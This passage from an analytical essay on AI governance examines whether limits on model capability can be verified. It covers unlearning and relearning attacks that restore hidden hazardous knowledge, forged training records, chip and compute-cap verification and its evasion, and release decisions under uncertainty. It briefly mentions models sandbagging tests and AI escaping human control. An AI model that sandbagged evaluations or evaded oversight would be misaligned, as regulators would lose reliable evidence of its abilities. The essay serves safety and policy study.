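Language models show a similar pattern. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) measures what a filtered model knows about the subject removed from its training data by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicts that subject equally well. In one small experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. Predicting them mostly required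 plain English, which the model could learn from any story.

As Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered models fell further behind on more technical subjects. The researchers suggest that small models improve mainly by learning how language works in general, while larger ones go on to learn facts about each subject, which a filtered model can't get from elsewhere. This is encouraging, because larger models could have been better at filling the gaps. But 5 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026, and predicting text is a poor test of whether a model could work out something it had never read. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model, which would require training it twice.

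A model can also look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

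O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a paper with a search tool could read it without the model's help. This makes experts less of a concern, but a novice who has the paper may still need someone to explain it. In the pathogen case, a filtered model with web access would help less than an unfiltered one, and how much less depends on what is online.

### Deleting or only hiding

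Filtering has to happen before training, and few developers want to retrain a large model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a model that has already been trained. Typical methods train the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while preserving its performance on others. RMU, one of the best known, pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it processes text on that subject.

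Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether such methods delete knowledge or only make it harder to reach. Take the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method had really deleted this, the weights would look no different had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, if *Y* is the true answer, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, then

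*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the rest had to come from knowledge still in the weights. For every unlearning method they tested on facts from a model's original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

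An auditor could run this test without trusting the developer's records, but the test can't prove that a fact is gone, because a better attack might still recover it. The test also needs facts that nobody could guess from one another, and skills are hard to divide up in this way. If a model relearned how to diagnose one failed experiment and could then diagnose another, the auditor wouldn't know whether the second ability had been in the model all along or had generalised from the first.

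Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, describes experiments in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had hidden. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the weakness to parts of the network that learn to suppress the knowledge while leaving it in place, and proposes a method that prevents these parts from forming. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which also tries to make unlearning resist retraining, warns that people may trust unlearning too much as a guarantee of safety and recommends independent audits alongside it.

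*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suppressed a subject in one model, then trained a blank network to imitate that model's outputs. Knowledge that the first model retains but never shows in its outputs should not reach the second. The copies did resist retraining better, but O'Brien and colleagues note that they had at most 500 million parameters and faced attacks of at most 500 steps. The imitation also took as many training steps as the original model had, which loses most of the saving in computation that makes unlearning attractive.

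The amount of retraining needed to undo a limit varies greatly between experiments. In one, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters.

| Method | Tokens to restore biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Tokens to restore medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
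| Filtering | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million | Not tested |
| Suppression during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Filtering looks nearly a thousand times more durable in one experiment than in the other. The experiments used different models, texts and attacks, so their figures can't be compared directly. For a standard such as "must withstand 50 million tokens" to make sense, a regulator would need to specify all three. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker pick whichever training settings worked fastest, as a real attacker would try to do.

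### Knowledge in a removable part

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Making it less strict would keep more harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

Their alternative lets the model read everything but controls where it stores what it learns. They reserve a small part of the network for biology, the unwanted subject. Text labelled biology can change only the reserved part. They switch that part off for some of the text labelled harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with no clear label can change any part of the network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

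This method is less affected by labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part starts to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change it more than it changes the rest of the network, so most of that knowledge still ends up in the part the developer will remove. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, though the model learned everything else about 6% more slowly.

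Roland and colleagues give each dangerous subject a separate module. One of their models, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, a model trained without the labelled dangerous text still learned the dangerous subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training. Their own model, with the modules switched off, matched an ordinary model only 60% of the way through. But they tested retraining with only half a million tokens, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

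Both methods require a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, or "experts". The method copies the experts that hazardous text relies on most, trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, and trains the router to send each kind of text to its own set. It then removes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to target the hazardous knowledge that remains.

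On one of the models, Qwen3.5, this method lowered the score on biological hazard questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed general knowledge by less than 3. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the hazard score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this further training and removes them again afterwards. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the hazard back, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone else trains the public version, which has no removable experts to absorb what the model relearns.

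### What defenders lose

A vaccine researcher needs much of the same virology as someone making a biological weapon, so a model that can't help the weapon maker will also be less useful to the researcher. Suppressing one subject also weakens a model in related subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine, their models got worse at biology too, though much less than at medicine.

Removable modules can avoid this problem, because a developer can give the full model to a vaccine laboratory and the reduced one to everybody else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could similarly start from a filtered model and train the missing material back in fairly cheaply. It says this would still be expensive for an adversary, which is hard to reconcile with the later estimates of under $100. O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving the model without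 the knowledge and giving trusted users a database for it to consult, which makes its ability to use what it reads an advantage.

These arrangements protect the public only if the company keeps the version with the module secure. Someone inside the company may misuse it, someone may steal it, or the company may give access to a customer who shouldn't have it. An outside verifier would have to confirm both that the public model lacks the module and that the company controls access to the version that has it. If a model runs only on the company's servers, the user can't see which version is answering.

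*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues against removing hazardous knowledge because hazardous and harmless science share too many concepts to separate cleanly. It proposes putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence in the training data, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns which responses to refuse. This might be better for science, but it does not limit the model's capabilities.

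### The same weights from different data

A regulator can't confirm that a developer trained a model without virology data by inspecting the model's weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different training data can produce the same weights.

Developers train on small batches of examples, and each step depends on the average effect of the batch. A toy model makes the problem easy to see. Let the whole model be a single number *w*, and let each step move it halfway towards the average of the batch:

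new *w* = *w* + ½ (batch average − *w*).

If *w* starts at 1 and the batch contains 2 and 8, the average is 5 and the new *w* is 3. A batch of 4 and 6 also gives 3. A developer who trained on 2 and 8 could give the regulator a record that lists 4 and 6, and the regulator's own calculation would match it.

Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches of training data that had nearly the same effect as the originals in real networks. They concluded that someone can prove they removed data only by letting others audit the process, since neither the final weights nor a saved record of the steps is enough. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that comparing a model with one retrained without the data is generally not auditable. It proposes testing instead whether the outputs are statistically independent of the information that was supposed to be removed.

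Forging a record is harder than the toy example suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the result of a training step varies when someone honestly repeats it. The result varies slightly because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The known forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who repeated the steps would notice. An exact forgery also has to use plausible examples, such as images with valid pixel values, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such examples may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

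Thudi's argument matters most for privacy law, where a person may have a right to have their data removed whatever the model does with it. How the weights were produced matters less for harmful capability, because two models with identical weights can do the same things. If harmless documents produced the same weights as virology papers, the resulting model would be just as dangerous. A clean training record is therefore evidence about what a model is likely to know, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so a regulator still has to test for it.

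### A proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could supply such a record in a form that others can check. The developer fixes the random starting point and the order of the data before training, then saves copies of the weights at intervals. After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the saved copies. Fixing the order in advance stops the developer from searching for convenient substitutes later.

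The verifier can rerun a few segments of the training to check whether training from one saved copy of the model produces the next. Rerunning every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a test that covers them all with less compute. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If the developer claims to have used certain documents in the fortieth segment, the copy saved at the end of that segment should predict a sample of them much better than the previous copy did. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

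Spot checks of a training record would catch a developer who had invented much of it, but they come with no mathematical guarantee and would almost certainly miss a few false entries. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten at random. The chance of missing every lie is about 3% if the developer lied about 300 segments, and 99% if the developer lied about one.

Dangerous knowledge takes up little space in the training data. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models amount to 0.06% of the original training data and would fit into one of those thousand segments. The test that needs less computation might detect a segment in which half the documents were false, but it would have far less evidence if the developer spread the same material over the whole run.

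A proof of training data also wouldn't show that the declared documents were harmless. Someone would still have to search them with a classifier that makes the mistakes described above, and the model might infer things that no document states. The proof wouldn't cover changes that users make to the weights after release, either. But an auditor who knows what a model was trained on can choose much better tests. For example, if the record includes many papers on viral transmission, the auditor can test that subject first.

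Choi's method also assumes that the verifier can see the developer's data and weights and will keep them secret. A company might give its own government this access, but a state would not give it to a rival. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they show that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and adds defences against two kinds of forged record. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of a full training run too slow to be practical.

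### Systems that are narrow or don't act

Another way to build in a limit is to restrict a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute danger lies in systems that are high in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be autonomous and general but not very intelligent, and a question-answering system may be general and intelligent but take no action by itself.

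Alongside caps on computing power, Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so the developer would pay for any harm even if nobody had been careless. A developer could avoid this liability by making a safety case that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has good enough guarantees of safety and control. The developer would have to verify this, and could often do so by building something less ambitious.

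Narrow systems are easier to verify because there is less to specify and test. Someone checking software that reads chest X-rays can test it on X-rays from the hospitals that will use it and confirm that it outputs only diagnoses from a fixed list. A developer can also freeze such a system once it has passed, which avoids having to certify a program that rewrites itself. But a narrow system can still be dangerous. A protein model that can't hold a conversation or order laboratory supplies might still help an expert design a virus.

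In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a general system designed to be passive, with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident reply. They hoped the system could speed up research and act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

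Probabilities are easy to check. If a system assigns a 90% probability to each of a thousand separate claims, roughly 900 of them should turn out to be true. An evaluator can score a predictor against known results without letting it take any actions, whereas an agent may have to act for hours before the evaluator can see what it will do. The usual limits of testing still apply.

The main objection, which Hatfield-Dodds raised about AI tools for writing software, is that a good predictor becomes an agent as soon as someone connects it to tools in a loop that carries out its suggestions. The predictor needs no goal of its own, because whoever builds the loop supplies one, and the predictor itself has not changed since it passed its tests.

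Whether a predictor stays passive therefore depends partly on its surroundings. A company that runs one on its own servers can refuse to connect it to anything and can watch for customers who send long chains of automated questions. An inspector can check these measures, but the control argument they support fails once someone else has the weights. The developer of an open-weight predictor can promise only to release it without the loop.

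Aguirre and Bengio are mainly worried about AI escaping human control, which a passive system would make less likely. A passive system would do much less to prevent misuse, because a system that accurately predicts which experiment will succeed would help someone planning a poisoning.

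## Can limits on computing power stand in for limits on ability?

If nobody can reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, governments could limit compute instead. Compute is the usual candidate because an inspector can count chips without understanding the model. Rival states could probably learn to verify a compute cap after a few years of serious work. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year.

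### Counting operations

Engineers measure training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights. For each token it reads, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that process the token count.)

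Take a model with 500 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens of training text, and a cap of 10^26 operations, the figure that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The run takes about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations,

or 60% of the cap. With twice as much text, it would take 1.2 × 10^26 and break the rule.

An inspector can also check the hardware. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, and 1,000 chips need about eight years. A state could therefore show that it can't break the rule quickly, whatever software it runs, by showing that it has only a few thousand such chips.

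Aguirre proposes two caps in *Keep the Future Human*. One limits the total compute behind any model output to 10^27 operations, and the other limits a running system to 10^20 operations per second. He accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk.

Computing power is a poor proxy for ability in the pathogen case. By the formula above, each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering experiments took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, about 4,400 times less than the cap. A hundred chips could repeat the run in a week. Nobody has shown that such a small model could coach a novice in a laboratory, but the models trained on unfiltered data did learn some of the relevant biology. A cap low enough to rule out such models would also ban much ordinary research. Compute caps are better suited to limiting the most capable general systems, which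 is what Aguirre wants them for.

### Finding the chips and accounting for them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking a rival state into two parts. The verifier has to confirm that the state's declared computing was what the state says it was, and that there was no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

The second part begins with a registry of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the chips, whereas a state could spread a training run over many small sites that would be hard to spot. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This would not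 reveal chips a state had hidden before the count, so inspectors would also need sales and factory records.

Chips might later report their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the server's message must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. A state that extracted the key could send the reply from another machine near the server while the chip worked elsewhere. The method therefore depends on tamper-proofing that current chips may lack.

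Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner can try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the verifier accepts the owner's account of 70 million of them. The other 2 million could have supplied about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the cap. At that rate, the owner would need almost three years to accumulate enough unexplained chip-hours to train one forbidden model.

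The verifier can check the figure of 70 million by re-running a sample of the declared work, much as Choi and colleagues proposed for records of training data. Neither state will let the other copy its models, so the verifier has to re-run the work in a data centre that both trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They also doubt that a verifier could identify training from a data centre's electricity use alone, because a state could disguise the pattern.

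Limits on network connections require less trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Groups that train one large model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For the 500-billion-parameter model, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to send at a megabyte per second. The same link could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second, so the chips could still answer users' questions. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which makes these limits less effective.

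### Six layers, and how long they would take

Baker and colleagues organise the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions already common | A state might break them, or not trust the supplier |
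| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Devices and analysis methods need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and verifiers re-run samples | Sensors, trusted computers and tests for faked work need development | Unsolved technical problems |
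| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Ready to set up | A small, loyal team may not talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Established practice | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | In use for other purposes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

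The layers that are ready now depend on people and may fail together. A state that staffed a secret project with a few hundred committed people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The hardware layers would provide more independent evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until much more research is done. They also warn that verification equipment could leak secrets or concentrate power. For devices that can switch off a country's chips as well as monitor them, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

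Estimates of the time needed are fairly encouraging. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test a secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing AI chips. The processor would sit beside the chip, take snapshots of its memory, and be able to destroy it if someone tampered with the enclosure. They expected most other methods to need years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides have inspected.

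Harack and colleagues base this judgment on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. This makes their forecast more persuasive than one that depends on cheats staying in one building. But nobody has tested the equipment against a determined government, and the five years begin only when governments start funding the work.

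### Lessons from arms control

Better verification has made treaties possible before. Harack and colleagues point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which followed new methods of verifying missiles. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Russia had violated it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares a possible compute treaty with earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. The closest in spirit may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which combined detailed technical limits with sophisticated verification. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is also relevant because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet, including their displacement and gun size. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. Several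 countries broke the treaty outright or in spirit, and Japan eventually gave notice to end it.

A compute cap is more like the naval limits than a count of warheads, because a warhead is itself the dangerous object, while computing operations are only an ingredient of a dangerous model. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI ability has been falling for years.

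Finke accepts that a cap on computing power would not pause AI, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models below it. He is mainly interested in when the parties should raise the cap. None of the treaties he surveyed lists conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly set out how a country may leave early, and such withdrawals have caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

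He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice would give the others time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

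The conditions for loosening the cap on computing power would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke rates progress in safety research as the most accurate sign that it is time to loosen the cap, but considers it only moderately verifiable. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. So the parties could enforce the cap for five years without measuring any model's abilities, but they would need a way to judge safety to raise it sensibly.

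### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months. An ability that takes *C* operations today will then take

*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

after *t* months. With a halving time of eight months, two years bring three halvings, so the ability becomes eight times cheaper. Developers who obeyed a cap of 10^26 operations could then build what would once have taken 8 × 10^26.

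*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates close to this one, in which the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. But the eight-month figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho also includes post-training. His best guess is that the compute needed falls about tenfold every year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

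MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates faster progress by looking at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the results are averaged. This measures how fast followers can match what others have already done, so it is most relevant to a country or company trying to catch up while under the cap. In the comments on the full version of the post, one reader argues that 60 is too high but that the older figure of about 3 is too low.

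| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Over two years | Time until a 10^26 cap permits what now takes 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month halving | 2.8 times | 8 times | 27 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 4 times | 40 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 100 times | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 2,500 times | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 256 times | 10 months |
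| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 3,600 times | 7 months |

Ho's guess is probably the best single figure because it draws on several methods and is meant to cover all of training. But the evidence for it is poor. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and the published estimates for pre-training have error ranges that together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, it would fall by a factor of 100,000 over the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for building a verification system.

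New data suggest that progress has since become faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

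This doesn't mean that the halving time is now seven times shorter, because a model's loss (another name for this score) falls when its developer uses more compute as well as when methods improve, and the data don't separate the two. gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pre-training, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up using compute it already had. If so, a cap could have prevented the scaling but not the research. The sample of code was also small. The finding is a good reason to distrust a halving time based on models from before 2024, but it doesn't provide a new halving time.

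### Lowering the cap

A treaty could keep up with better methods by lowering the cap. At Ho's rate, the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations in two years to keep the permitted level of ability the same. Inspectors would then be looking for a run that 1,000 chips could finish in 29 days, instead of one that needed 100,000 chips to finish in that time.

The other checks would become less reliable too. The 2 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would be enough to train almost three forbidden models. A group of 128 chips behind a slow connection would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations, but only seven months to reach 10^24. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the new limit would fall below that scale. Faster chips would make this worse, as Aguirre acknowledges.

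Developers could instead agree to limit the loss, as Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* shortly before OpenAI proposed its shared thresholds. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same, so a limit on loss doesn't weaken as pre-training methods improve. For this reason, one METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it "directionally much better than just compute." But inspectors can't infer loss from a count of chips, so they would need to test the model. Different developers also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

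### Abilities that come after pre-training

Loss also misses everything a developer does after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on one capability measure as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pre-training scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just above that level would have permitted nearly all the company's progress in those years.

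*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's, but lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Two of Anthropic's concerns, as Lorica summarises them, are that developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

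A compute cap can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but even the total can be a misleading measure of ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A cap set between those two amounts would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the more capable model.

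A model also uses compute while it is running. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 500-billion-parameter model needs 10^12 operations per token. If it reasoned for ten million tokens about one problem, it would use 10^19 operations, or a ten-millionth of the training cap. Reasoning for longer can make a model considerably more capable, but a limit on training doesn't cover the compute this uses, and adding that compute to the total would make almost no difference.

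Aguirre's speed limit is meant for this, but it is very high. At 10^20 operations per second, the same model could produce 100 million tokens per second, enough for two million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The limit might restrain a superintelligence made of many connected systems, but it wouldn't affect one person using one copy. It would also become less effective over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and that better algorithms alone account for a factor of about three.

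Developers can also save compute by training a model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, which nobody has shown, a copy would need 3 × 10^24 operations. A treaty could count the teacher's compute towards the copy's total, but an inspector would then need to know where the training text came from. Someone who had collected the answers through an ordinary customer account could claim they came from another source.

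A worldwide cap would leave fewer strong models to copy from, but it wouldn't remove models trained before it took effect, including open-weight ones.

### What a cap still slows

Baker and colleagues are clear that an inspector who finds no violation has verified only that a state obeyed a rule about inputs. Even if a verifier can confirm that a model took fewer than some number of operations, someone has to show separately that the rule deals with the danger.

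Defenders of caps can answer that an imperfect limit is still worth having if it slows progress, and that the erosion figures leave out the growth in compute that a cap prevents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a cap stopped that growth, then after two years developers would have one twenty-fifth of the compute for a training run that they would have had without it, however fast their methods improved.

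Two years with a cap would bring as much progress as 14 months without one, using Ho's tenfold figure for methods, or as much as about nine months, using the eight-month halving time. The cap would delay progress substantially but fall far short of halting it. Both estimates assume that methods would improve as fast with a cap as without one.

A cap on computing power might well slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 may have come from two innovations that give larger gains as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. If future innovations are similar, developers who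 can't train larger models won't get the full benefit of them.

The evidence for this is still limited. The researchers ran experiments with at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated the trend to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that progress would be slower at a fixed scale, but guesses that the effect on the companies' own figures is small. He thinks they measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

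AI itself may also do more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of compute, although a shortage could still slow progress later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what would happen if AI improved AI while the amount of hardware and the number of human researchers stayed the same. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. His model includes the chips that run automated researchers but not shortages of compute for training or experiments, so it doesn't predict what would happen under a training cap. It does suggest that a training cap might also need a limit on running AI researchers.

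The rate at which methods become more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, more than all the other factors he could measure combined. A treaty organisation would also need to know this rate to decide how far to lower a cap each year. The developers have the best data on it, and Davidson wants them to publish that data.

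## What should be done when a limit cannot be verified?

A developer or regulator has to decide on a model's release even if nobody can establish whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. Some researchers would not build or release such a model until someone had shown it to be safe. Anthropic and OpenAI would act as if it had the ability, add safeguards and release it in stages. Others think harm depends mainly on how and where people use a model, so they would apply rules and defences to that use. These groups disagree about several factual questions and about how large a harm to plan for.

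### Deciding with 7% doubt

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. A test finds the ability in 70% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability, and the test catches 140 of them. The other 60 pass, along with all 800 harmless models. The chance that a model has the ability after passing is therefore

60 / (60 + 800) ≈ 7%.

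To see whether 7% is low enough, suppose that release would bring 10 units of benefit, and would cause *H* units of harm if the model had the ability. Safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm but reduce the benefit by 1 unit, partly because they would turn away some honest users. On average, releasing the model as it is would be worth 10 − 0.07*H*, releasing it with safeguards would be worth 9 − 0.007*H*, and withholding it would be worth nothing.

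| Harm (*H*) | Release as it is | Release with safeguards | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0 | Release as it is |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 | 0 | Add safeguards |
| 1,000 | −60 | 2 | 0 | Add safeguards |
| 10,000 | −690 | −61 | 0 | Withhold |

The best choice changes from releasing the system without safeguards to releasing it with them when *H* reaches about 16, and to withholding it when *H* reaches about 1,300. Two people who agree about the test can therefore disagree about whether and how to release the system, because one is worried about a wave of fraud and the other about an epidemic.

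The developer could also wait for better evidence. If *H* is 2,000, releasing the model with safeguards would lose 5 units on average, so the developer should withhold it for now. If the model then passed a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance that it had the ability would fall to about 2.2%, and releasing it with safeguards would be worth 4.6 units. The second test is worth running if the delay would lose less than about 4 units. If the model was sandbagging, though, the delay would gain very little.

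### Withholding a model until someone shows it is safe

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence. He concludes that the problem isn't solvable and that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake.

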